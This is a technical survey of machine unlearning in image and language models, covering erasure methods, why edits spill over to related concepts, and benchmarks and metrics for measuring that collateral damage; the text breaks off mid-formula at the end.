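# Measuring the side effects of machine unlearning in generative models

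## What unlearning is and how it can damage what should stay

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen concept, skill or body of knowledge, called the target, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a model can do something it should not, such as repeat private data, imitate a living artist, draw nude images or help someone build a biological weapon. Image-model researchers usually call it concept erasure. Ideally, unlearning would remove the target and leave everything else unchanged, but published methods fall short of this. The unintended loss of ability or quality outside the target is called spillover degradation. The term comes from *Erasing More Than Intended?* by Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), who built the EraseBench tests for image models.

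Machine unlearning is older than today's generative models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces it to privacy regulation and the need to delete particular training examples from deployed systems. In that setting, the training data splits into a forget set, which contains the examples to delete, and the remainder. The ideal result is clearly defined as the model that training on the remainder alone would have produced. Exact unlearning produces that model, and approximate unlearning tries to come close with less computation.

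The definition of unlearning is less clear for generative models. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes point-wise unlearning, which stops a model from reproducing specific samples, from concept-wise unlearning, which stops it from producing anything that contains a given concept. Nobody can list every training image from which a model learned to depict nudity, for example, so the forget set for a concept is often just a name or a few prompts.

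The retain set and the retain test are easy to confuse, and many papers call both the "retain set". The retain set is the data a method uses during unlearning to preserve other abilities. The retain test is the held-out set of prompts an evaluator later uses to measure those abilities. In *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and must then forget some of them. Researchers often use the questions about the other invented authors both to train the unlearning method and to test it. A good score on those questions shows only that the method preserved answers it was trained to preserve. TOFU also has questions about real authors and world facts, which *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as progressively less relevant to the forget set.

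Another remedy is to filter unwanted material out of the data before training, but this requires a whole new training run each time someone discovers a new problem. Filtering can also miss things. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image model trained on filtered data, still generated nudity. A retrained model is also an imperfect standard for judging unlearning. Feng and colleagues point out that two retraining runs reach different solutions, and that the remaining data may resemble the deleted data so closely that the model learns the target anyway.

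### From prompt to output

Most of the image experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly released model made of three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The U-Net starts from random noise and, guided by those vectors, removes a little of it at each of many steps. A decoder expands the result into a full-size picture.

The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, one matrix turns a word's vector into a "key" and another turns it into a "value". The layer compares every region of the half-finished image with the keys and adds the values of the words that match. The other layers of the U-Net don't receive the prompt directly, but they hold a good deal of visual knowledge and help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". An unlearning method can therefore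 change the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the U-Net, and the choice affects how far the damage spreads.

A language model passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vectors between layers are called hidden activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It uses the same weights for every input, whether the question is about anthrax or yoghurt.

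### Methods for image models

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the model away from the target. It needs only the target's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in a half-finished image twice, once with the target as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the concept contributes. ESD trains the new weights to go the opposite way:

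$$N_{\text{new}} = N_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,(N_{\text{target}} - N_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $N_{\text{target}}$ is the frozen copy's prediction when the prompt is the target, and $N_{\text{blank}}$ is its prediction with no prompt. The edited model learns to predict $N_{\text{new}}$ when the prompt names the target, and $\eta$ is the strength of the push. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When the target was Van Gogh, ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in other painters' styles, while ESD-x acted mainly on prompts that named him. ESD-u's wider effect is useful for removing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images don't mention nudity.

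Closed-form editing requires no training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presented UCE, which solves one least-squares problem for the new key and value matrices. The solution maps the target's vector to the output of a substitute (an artist's name to "art", for example) and keeps the outputs for a list of preserved concepts as close as possible to the originals. The edit takes less than a minute. MACE, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), combines closed-form editing with training. A closed-form step first removes traces of the target from the other words in the prompt. MACE then trains a small add-on module for each target and merges the modules with a second closed-form step, for up to 100 concepts.

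Other methods train against adversarial prompts, because users can often bring back an erased concept by rewording the prompt. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original weights fixed and inserts small "eraser" modules after the cross-attention layers, amounting to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters. It alternates between finding prompts that revive the target and training the erasers to block them. A penalty limits changes to regions of the image where the target does not appear. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which uses a similar training process but edits the text encoder, with a retain set of ordinary prompts to protect image quality.

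These methods are now baselines for newer kinds of models, though not all of them transfer. One baseline in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD's loss to flow-matching models, which predict a velocity, whereas older models predict noise. MACE depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) judges it inapplicable to image models that generate pictures token by token.

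### Methods for language models

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used it in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* to make models forget specific passages. Because the loss has no upper limit, examples the model has already forgotten continue to change the weights as strongly as before, and the model drifts further from its original state.

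Gradient difference balances forgetting against retention by minimising $R(\theta) - \rho F(\theta)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $R$ is the loss on the retain set, $F$ is the loss on the forget set and $\rho$ controls how strongly the method pushes the model to forget. How much it preserves depends on what the retain set contains.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the runaway push itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced the gradient-ascent loss with

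$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ compares the probability that the new model gives a forbidden answer with the probability the original gave it. Differentiating shows that each example's gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so forgotten examples stop pushing. As $\beta$ approaches zero the multiplier stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

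Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. RMU scrambles the hidden activations in a few layers when the model processes forget-set text, and keeps them near their original values for retain-set text. ELM, from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), instead trains the model towards a next-token distribution with the concept suppressed, and adds one loss term to protect other knowledge and another to keep the text fluent. The fluency term is needed because unlearning can garble the model's output. When the researchers replaced the suppressed distribution with a random one, the model's reply to a question on alphaviruses included the phrase "differences in gene polynom between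 alpha viruses Generate".

### Why an edit to one concept moves others

Concepts share weights and internal representations, a condition researchers call entanglement. A closed-form edit shows it in its barest form. TIME, the method that UCE generalises, changes a cross-attention matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ so that the target's vector $c$ gives a new output $v^*$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the total change to the matrix. Solve that for a single target and the output for any other word vector $d$ moves by

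$$(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\;\frac{c\cdot d}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

The first factor is how far the edit moves the target, and the second is how much the two words' vectors overlap. A word whose vector is at right angles to that of "cat" does not move, while "tiger" probably moves a good deal. UCE's list of preserved concepts counteracts this movement for the words on it, but protects other words only to the extent that they resemble something on the list.

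Gradient methods follow the same logic. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out how far gradient difference leaves a linear regression from the model retrained without the forget set. On the retained examples the gap is

$$\frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{rf}\left(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\right)^{-1}e_f$$

with $n$ the number of training examples and $e_f$ the retrained model's errors on the forget set. $K_{ff}$ records how distinctive the forget examples are and how much they overlap with one another, and it amplifies the push. $K_{rf}$, which the paper calls retain cross-leverage, measures how strongly a change aimed at the forget examples carries over into outputs on the retained ones. If it is zero, nothing spills over. The formula is exact for linear regression and a local approximation for neural networks, which Zhao and colleagues checked on small image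 classifiers.

The same analysis implies that retraining without the forget set also changes the outputs on other data, again in proportion to the overlap. Some of the change that might be counted as damage to a neighbour (a non-target concept close to the target in meaning, appearance or wording) would therefore also appear in a model that had never seen the target.

In diffusion models, concepts are also entangled across the denoising steps. Lu and colleagues give the example of two actors, Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. In the early steps, a portrait of either is a vague face, and the identity becomes clear only later. An edit that changes the early steps to remove Walker can therefore remove other people named Paul too. MACE concentrates its training on later steps to avoid this. The vectors for the words in a prompt also carry information about one another. When Lu and colleagues replaced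 the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-text token, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

In language models, the overlap lies in the activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU-style methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the dangerous knowledge, even though different kinds of knowledge overlap in the same space. A harmless question about how viruses enter cells is likely to produce activations in much of the region that RMU scrambles.

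### Kinds of side effect

Spillover takes several forms, and a test for one can easily miss the rest.

- A neighbour disappears. After several methods had erased "koala", Amara and colleagues found that the models could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly.
- Image quality drops. When Zhang and colleagues first combined ESD with adversarial training to remove nudity, the success rate of attacks fell from 73% to 43%. But FID, a measure of how far generated images depart from real ones (lower is better), rose from 18.2 to 26.5, against 16.7 for the original model. This was the result that led them to add a retain set.
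- Attributes attach to the wrong object. As an invented example, a model that has lost "cat" might answer "a black dog on a white sofa" with a white dog on a black sofa. Every item is present and the picture is still wrong.
- Safe questions get wrong or garbled answers. In the NPO experiments on TOFU, gradient ascent alone soon drove the score for general usefulness to zero, and the model ended up producing gibberish.
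- Social bias shifts. Gandikota and colleagues warn that an edit which makes a model draw more female doctors may also change the gender of its teachers. Erasure could have a similar effect, because the model has to fill the space the target used to occupy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, expect gendered or racial patterns to enter this way, though they offer the point as a concern and do not measure it.

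### How early work judged success

In early papers, researchers mostly checked whether the target was gone and whether a general score had stayed roughly the same. Jang and colleagues reported "little to no degradation" in the general language modelling of larger models. RMU is usually tested on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says that RMU can lower the WMDP biology score without greatly reducing the MMLU score. To get a general score for image models, evaluators generated images from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They computed FID on these images, along with a CLIP score for how well each image matched its caption.

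Other measurements in the ESD paper show damage that such scores don't detect. With nudity removed at strength $\eta=1$, FID on COCO improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68, and the CLIP score barely changed (0.1592 to 0.1585). Yet a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. At $\eta=3$ the drop doubled to 14%, while the CLIP score was 0.1586. Removing whole object classes did more harm. Across ten models, each with one class erased, average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%, and erasing "French horn" lowered it to 49.4%.

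Even that check was lenient, because its ten classes, which include a fish, a church, a petrol pump and a parachute, were chosen to be easy to tell apart. UCE showed no average loss on the same classes (79.8% against 78.2%), which is encouraging for distant concepts but doesn't show what happened to closely related ones, such as the trombone.

General tests can miss the damage unlearning does, largely because they average over many prompts. Entanglement concentrates the damage near the target, where a general test has few prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred concerns a neighbour of the target, and the edited model fails all of these. The overall score drops by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

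## Deciding which losses count as side effects

An evaluator needs prompts close to the target to catch damage there, but people disagree most about these prompts. If a model that can no longer paint like Van Gogh also fails at "a post-impressionist field", one reader will see damage and another will see thorough unlearning. The evaluator should therefore start by listing what the model must lose, what it must keep and what is disputed. This list should be written before any results come in, because afterwards it is tempting to count an awkward failure as something the model had to lose.

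### One target and eight prompts

Suppose a developer wants an image model to stop imitating Van Gogh's style. (His paintings are out of copyright, so he stands in for a living artist.) The "Style" column below sorts eight invented prompts according to that aim. The other columns sort them according to more specific purposes that could motivate the same request.

| Prompt | Style | Copyright | Privacy | Safety (forgery) |
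|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh | go | disputed | stay | go |
| *The Starry Night* | go | go | stay | go |
| a night sky in thick, swirling brushstrokes | disputed | stay | stay | go |
| a post-impressionist field | disputed | stay | stay | disputed |
| a painting by Cézanne | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| a man reading a biography of Vincent van Gogh | stay | stay | disputed | stay |
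| a photograph of Vincent van Gogh at his front door | stay | stay | go | stay |
| a photograph of sunflowers in a vase | stay | stay | stay | stay |

When the target is Van Gogh's style, the prompt about brushstrokes is disputed because it doesn't name him, yet a good answer could look a lot like his work. A user who asks for "a post-impressionist field" could equally expect something like Gauguin or Seurat, and we can't tell which from the wording.

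Copyright changes which losses count as side effects because it protects particular works. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that US copyright law protects a work's expression but not its ideas. Courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the original, and no formula captures that test. A new image of a wheat field in Van Gogh's style would be a problem only if it too closely resembled one of his own paintings. A parody of *The Starry Night* might be lawful even though it resembles the painting more than most imitations do. None of the unlearning methods the paper describes can distinguish a lawful parody from an unlawful copy.

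When the goal is privacy, the target is the man himself, and the model can keep his style. It is then debatable whether worse results on the biography prompt count as a side effect, because the book's cover may show his face. Similarly, a request to delete someone's pictures from the training data may or may not cover family photos or photos with the person in the background.

A painter's style is hardly dangerous, so the example in the safety column assumes that the developer wants to stop forgers. The model must then not produce the style for any prompt, including the description of swirling brushstrokes. Some people, such as a conservator who studies brushwork, have a good use for the same ability. Li and colleagues warn that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cyber security, may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the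 original to approved users, such as virologists. Whether a loss matters can therefore depend on who will receive the unlearned model.

Evaluators should report scores for disputed prompts separately, so that readers who would classify those prompts differently can recalculate the total. Evaluations of language models need the same kind of list, and in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) annotate one for each topic they remove.

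### Unavoidable and incidental loss

Removing the target completely may require removing some harmless knowledge too. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a capability, unlike a single fact, arises from many pieces of knowledge. A model may therefore rebuild a removed capability from pieces that are harmless on their own. For example, it may use basic programming concepts to rebuild a security exploit. Removing any of those concepts to keep the exploit from coming back will also make the model fail some harmless programming questions.

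*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loss unavoidable and distinguishes it from incidental loss, which comes only from co-occurrence in the training text. For example, making a model forget one researcher may also make it forget another whose name often appears alongside the first, even if their work is unrelated.

In the Van Gogh example, losing thick, swirling brushstrokes may be unavoidable, because a user could otherwise combine them with a village at night and get much of the style back. Losing the ability to produce photographs of sunflowers would be incidental. Unlearning might damage that ability because captions often mention sunflowers alongside the painter, but being able to produce such photographs doesn't help a user imitate him.

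The argument that some loss is unavoidable can be used to excuse too much. Barez and colleagues support it with examples but don't measure how often models rebuild capabilities this way. Almost any science is also a component of something dangerous. Bogen and colleagues note that a school chemistry course is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would probably be overbroad. Removing the knowledge may not even prevent the dangerous capability, since a user can supply what is missing in the prompt.

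A rough test of whether a lost fact counts as a side effect is to supply it in the prompt and check whether the target capability returns. If it does, the fact was part of the target. If it doesn't, the loss was probably a side effect, although the capability would also fail to return if it were missing other pieces.

### Concepts inside other concepts

Many targets contain smaller concepts and belong to larger ones. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges concepts in a tree and bases its test prompts on the rule that removing a concept should also remove everything below it but nothing else. Removing "vehicle" should therefore remove "car", while removing "car" should spare "bus".

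The rule is clear for concepts below and beside the target in the tree but harder to apply to those above it. If the target is "car", then "vehicle" must stay, although a car is a natural way to depict a vehicle. The evaluator has to decide whether drawing a car in response to "vehicle" counts as a failure of removal, and whether drawing only buses counts as damage. "A post-impressionist field" is disputed for the same reason, since post-impressionism is the larger category to which Van Gogh belongs. Some concepts also have two parents. A toy car is both a toy and, in a sense, a car, so placing it under only one of them determines whether it should be removed, even if nobody has considered the question.

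### Original or retrained reference

The evaluator also needs a reference model to compare with the unlearned one, usually either the original model or a model retrained without the forget set.

The original is what users had before. They notice when an answer gets worse, whatever the reason, and the comparison needs no extra training. Rinberg and colleagues measure change this way:

$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

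Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the unlearned one, and $U$ is the share of questions about concept $c$ that a model answers correctly. A knowledge hole is also defined relative to the original model: it is a valid, harmless question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

The drawback of using the original model as the reference is that some correct losses look like damage. Suppose the forget set contains the only training article that mentions a painter's pupil. A model trained without the article would have no information about the pupil, so it would be odd to count losing that information as a fault of the unlearning method. A model retrained without the forget set shows which losses follow from the missing data alone. This makes it the natural reference for a privacy request, which asks the developer to undo the use of particular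 data.

A retrained model is a weaker guide for copyright and safety, because it may still be able to produce the target. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw him. The reference model also depends on what the developer chooses to leave out of the training data. A developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman must still decide whether to remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

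For safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes another standard, under which restoring the capability would ideally cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. This standard applies to removal, but doesn't help to judge what happened to everything else.

Retraining from scratch is often too expensive for the largest models because it throws away all the earlier training. The evaluator also needs at least two retrained models to know how much difference between runs is normal.

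In most copyright and safety evaluations, the original model is therefore the better reference for prompts in the must-stay group, since users should still get good answers to these whatever the training data contained. A retrained model, if one exists, is most useful for the disputed prompts. If the retrained model also fails at "a post-impressionist field", the unlearning method has done no worse on that prompt than leaving Van Gogh out of the training data would have.

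### TOFU and UnlearnCanvas

Two test beds make a retrained reference practical by first teaching the model the target. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a small dataset that includes the target, then fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained model on the same dataset without the target. The second copy is the reference.

In TOFU, the target is 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the biographies from preset details such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. Because the authors don't exist, the model's original training data can't have included them, and the reference model has no knowledge of the ones it wasn't trained on.

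TOFU scores removal by "forget quality", which starts from a ratio for each question $q$ about a forgotten author:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect ones. The evaluator computes the ratio for every forget-set question with both the unlearned model and the reference. The forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two sets of ratios, so a high value means that the test found no significant difference between them. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and none reached the usual threshold of 0.05 when the forget set covered only two authors. Some reached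 it with larger forget sets, but only after the models had become unusable.

TOFU measures side effects with the harmonic mean of nine scores covering the other authors, real authors and world facts. One score near zero pulls the mean down, so good results elsewhere can't conceal a severe loss in one area.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built the counterpart for images in *UnlearnCanvas*. They used Fotor, a photo-editing service, to render 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles, including Van Gogh's. After fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the results, they removed one style or object at a time from the model and had a classifier label the pictures it then generated. When Van Gogh's style is removed, "in-domain" accuracy measures whether the model can still produce the other styles, and "cross-domain" accuracy whether it can still draw the objects.

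ESD and UCE had almost the same removal success rate, 98.6% and 98.4% when averaged over the styles they removed, but ESD preserved much more. It kept 81% accuracy on other styles and 94% on objects, while UCE kept 60% and 48%. Six of the nine methods tested did worse on objects than on other styles. The must-stay list therefore needs distant prompts, such as the sunflower photograph, as well as close ones like the Cézanne.

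Narrower targets, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, were even harder to remove without damaging related concepts. ESD removed these combinations 91% of the time, but accuracy fell to 5% on other objects in the same style and to 15% on the same object in other styles. Accuracy on unrelated prompts was 84%, so a test using only those prompts would have missed most of the damage.

*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) still takes styles from UnlearnCanvas, including Van Gogh. But the dataset's labels don't allow for a disputed group. Picasso and Cubism are separate styles there, so a method that removes Picasso has to preserve Cubism in full.

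The retrained reference is also less free of the excluded content than in TOFU, because Stable Diffusion could imitate Van Gogh before any of this fine-tuning, as the ESD experiments showed. Leaving his style out of the fine-tuning data removes only the dataset's version of it. Even small retraining runs add up when each missing style needs its own reference model, and *GUDA* (2026), which took this approach, covered only 16 of the 60 styles to keep the computation feasible.

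### Comparing whole distributions with FADE

Forget quality depends heavily on which answers the test uses. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls it "highly sensitive" and reports it only in an appendix. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), Cho, Hwang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from the open language model Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is perfect. Yet in the examples they print, the model still gave the forbidden answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05. Even −5.03 is far from a pass, because it means a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, but the improvement would have misled anyone who relied on it.

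An alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), compares the distribution of outputs that the unlearned model could produce for a prompt with the distribution that the retrained model could produce. It doesn't use fixed answers.

1. Take a prompt $c$ from the forget set and sample 100 answers from each model.
2. Compute the probability that each model assigns to every answer, including the other model's.
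3. For the retrained model's answers, average the logarithm of how much more likely they are under the retrained model than under the unlearned one.
4. Do the reverse for the unlearned model's answers, and add the two averages.

In symbols, with $p_r$ for the retrained model and $p_u$ for the unlearned one,

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right]$$

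FADE is zero for identical models and has no upper limit. Suppose the question is what job an unknown author's father had. The retrained model outputs "dermatologist" 49% of the time, "photographer" 49% and "I don't know" 2%. The unlearned model outputs "I don't know" 98% of the time and each of the two jobs 1%. FADE is then about 7.5, although neither model has the information needed to answer.

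Computing the exact probability of an image under a diffusion model takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues use denoising errors to estimate how much the two models' probabilities differ. They add noise to a sampled image, have both models predict the noise, and sum the weighted differences between their errors over 100 steps. The estimate assumes that the standard bound on likelihood is about equally loose for both models. They justify this by the models' shared design and largely identical training data, but the assumption is less safe when an unlearning method has changed a model a lot.

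On TOFU, none of the five methods tested brought FADE down to the level found between retrained models with different random seeds. Gradient ascent and gradient difference made it worse as unlearning went on. Inverted hinge loss came close to the best possible forget quality and usefulness when removing 10% of the authors, but it was still far from the retrained model by FADE. When asked about one author's father, the retrained models gave plausible jobs such as dermatologist or videographer. The model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", and the one unlearned with inverted hinge loss repeated "the".

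The results for Van Gogh on UnlearnCanvas include ESD and three other fine-tuning methods (EDiff, SalUn and SHS). "Original" means Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the full dataset.

| Model | Van Gogh prompts with no Van Gogh style detected | Accuracy on other styles | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98% | 108.2 |
| Retrained | 99% | 93% | 1.92 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 327.8 |
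| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 149.2 |

ESD and EDiff have nearly perfect scores on the standard removal metric. But all four methods left the model further from the retrained one, as measured by FADE, than it had been before unlearning. The pictures suggest why. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retrained models used a wrong but consistent style, with wavy backgrounds in brown and blue, while ESD and EDiff produced pictures with hardly any style.

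The table also shows that the size of a side effect can depend on the reference model. ESD's accuracy on other styles is 26 points below the original model's but 21 points below the retrained model's. Some of this difference may come from the experiment's design, because retraining excluded Monet and Picasso as well as Van Gogh.

A high FADE on the forget set shows that the unlearned model responds to the target differently from a model that never learned it, which isn't evidence of spillover. Whether the difference is bad depends on the purpose of unlearning. It can be bad for privacy, since an observer who gets a plain picture only when asking for Van Gogh can infer what the developer removed. For safety, a refusal is usually better than a plausible guess, yet FADE penalises it heavily. To measure side effects, the evaluator has to compute FADE on prompts for content the model should retain,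 where a large value means that the model has changed in ways that the absence of the forget data can't explain.

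## Testing related concepts in image models

To measure damage close to the target, an evaluator chooses related concepts, writes prompts for them, generates images with the original and the unlearned model, and counts how often the requested concept appears. The result depends heavily on which concepts are chosen, yet some papers use only a few. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) removes cartoon characters such as Snoopy and Mickey Mouse and measures preservation, by FID, on three other concepts: Pikachu, dogs and legislators. Legislators have so little in common with Snoopy that damage to that concept would be surprising. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for concentrating on removal and giving little attention to concepts that look alike but are distinct.

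EraseBench, HUB and SEE are larger suites that choose neighbouring concepts in different ways. All three show that unlearning damages other concepts, but their estimates of the damage differ widely, especially for UCE.

### Listing neighbours by relation

Amara and colleagues built EraseBench around four relations between a target concept and its neighbours. Each target also has paraphrases, which unlearning should also remove.

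| Relation | Target | Should go too | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | cat | kitten, tabby, British shorthair | tiger, cheetah, lynx, panther |
| Artistic style | Van Gogh | a description of his style without his name | Cézanne, Émile Bernard |
| Subset-superset | goldfish | a description without the word | guppy, clownfish |
| Binomial pair | sun | solar star | moon |

The researchers asked a language model to suggest paraphrases and similar concepts for each target. They also drew on the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took the artists from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. People then checked whether existing image models could draw each concept well and dropped the concepts that models consistently got wrong. This screening is worth copying because it avoids counting failures that existed before unlearning as side effects.

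Google's Gemini Flash wrote more than 10 prompts for each remaining concept. They range from "an image of a tiger" to a description of a tiger on a rocky outcrop with mountains and a blue sky behind it. Each model generated 10 images per prompt from different random seeds, for a total of over 100 images per concept.

The relations cover different kinds of entanglement. A lynx and a cat look alike, while a key and a lock look different but often appear in the same captions. Nearly all the pairs in the subset-superset group are siblings, such as latte and espresso or crocodile and alligator, so the group can't be used to test whether removing "goldfish" harms "fish". The published list also gives "violin" as a neighbour of "emerald", presumably by mistake. Other choices are debatable, such as requiring a model that has unlearned nudity to keep the Venus de Milo.

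### Finding neighbours automatically

People who list neighbours by hand will miss the ones that don't occur to them. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead finds neighbours with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP's text encoder, so words that CLIP places close together are likely to be entangled in the image model too.

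The HUB benchmark has 33 targets: celebrities, artists, cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe image. The 2025 version tests "pinpoint-ness" in three steps.

1. Find the 100 words in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, that CLIP scores as most similar to the target.
2. Generate 10 images for each word with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the word.
3. Report the share of the 1,000 images that show what the word names.

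The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 59.2%, averaged over the four target categories. UCE scored 53.5%, Receler 31.6%, MACE 30.6% and ESD 26.0%. Selective Amnesia, a method adapted from continual learning, scored 13.1%.

The automatic search found neighbours that few people would have listed. Before Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu, 8 out of 10 banana prompts produced a banana. After the removal, only 6 did with UCE, 4 with MACE, 2 with ESD and 1 with Receler. The drop probably occurred because Pikachu and bananas are both yellow. Removing Mickey Mouse reduced the success rate for Minnie Mouse prompts from 9 out of 10 to zero with all four methods. UCE's average over the 100 words fell by only 12 points after the same removal, so the average alone would not have shown that the model could no longer produce Minnie in the test.

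Ten images per word are too few for fine comparisons, and a change from 8 to 6 could easily be chance. The low starting score suggests that many of the words were hard for the original model to draw. Moon and colleagues describe no step that filters out words for the target itself, and for a target like nudity, some of the closest words should disappear. UCE lost 11 points in one category and almost nothing in another, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the larger loss was for artists or celebrities.

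Reusing the other targets as controls takes less work, because it needs no new prompts or classifiers. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) removed 10 objects and three artists' styles, one at a time, and tested each edited model on the 12 concepts it should still have, with 10 images for each. UCE scored 75.0%, the two versions of ESD about 71% and gradient ascent 52.2%. The comparison has no score for the original model, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much each one lowered the score. The objects are also almost the same easily distinguished classes that Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD, so the test mostly covers distant concepts.

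### How the scorers work and where they go wrong

Thousands of pictures are too many for people to check, so evaluators rely on other models to recognise what is in them. A common choice is CLIP zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the concepts in the test. The evaluator supplies a list of labels $t_1,\dots,t_K$, and the classifier assigns picture $x$ to the label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

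$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's image encoder and $g$ its text encoder. The result depends on which labels are in the list. If few are similar to the correct label, CLIP still labels a deformed tiger "tiger" because no other label fits better, but if many are, it can give a good picture a near-synonym instead. This may explain an odd result in EraseBench, where CLIP recognised only 53% of the original model's pictures of seals but 74% after UCE had removed "seal". If the labels included "harbor seal" and "fur seal", CLIP could have assigned many good pictures of seals to those.

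Question-answering scorers use a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. Gecko, the scorer used in EraseBench, breaks a prompt into several questions and reports the share answered correctly. Amara and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 to write and answer the questions. The answers show which part of a prompt went wrong, but correct answers about the background can hide the loss of the subject. After MACE had removed "cat", the model drew the rocky outcrop from the tiger prompt without the tiger, and the image still earned points for the scenery.

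A single yes-or-no question about the subject avoids that problem, but the answer can still be wrong. Moon and colleagues measured how often two vision-language models recognise a concept that is present (the true positive rate, $a$) and how often they report one that is absent (the false positive rate, $b$). If the concept is really in a share $p$ of the pictures, the expected score is

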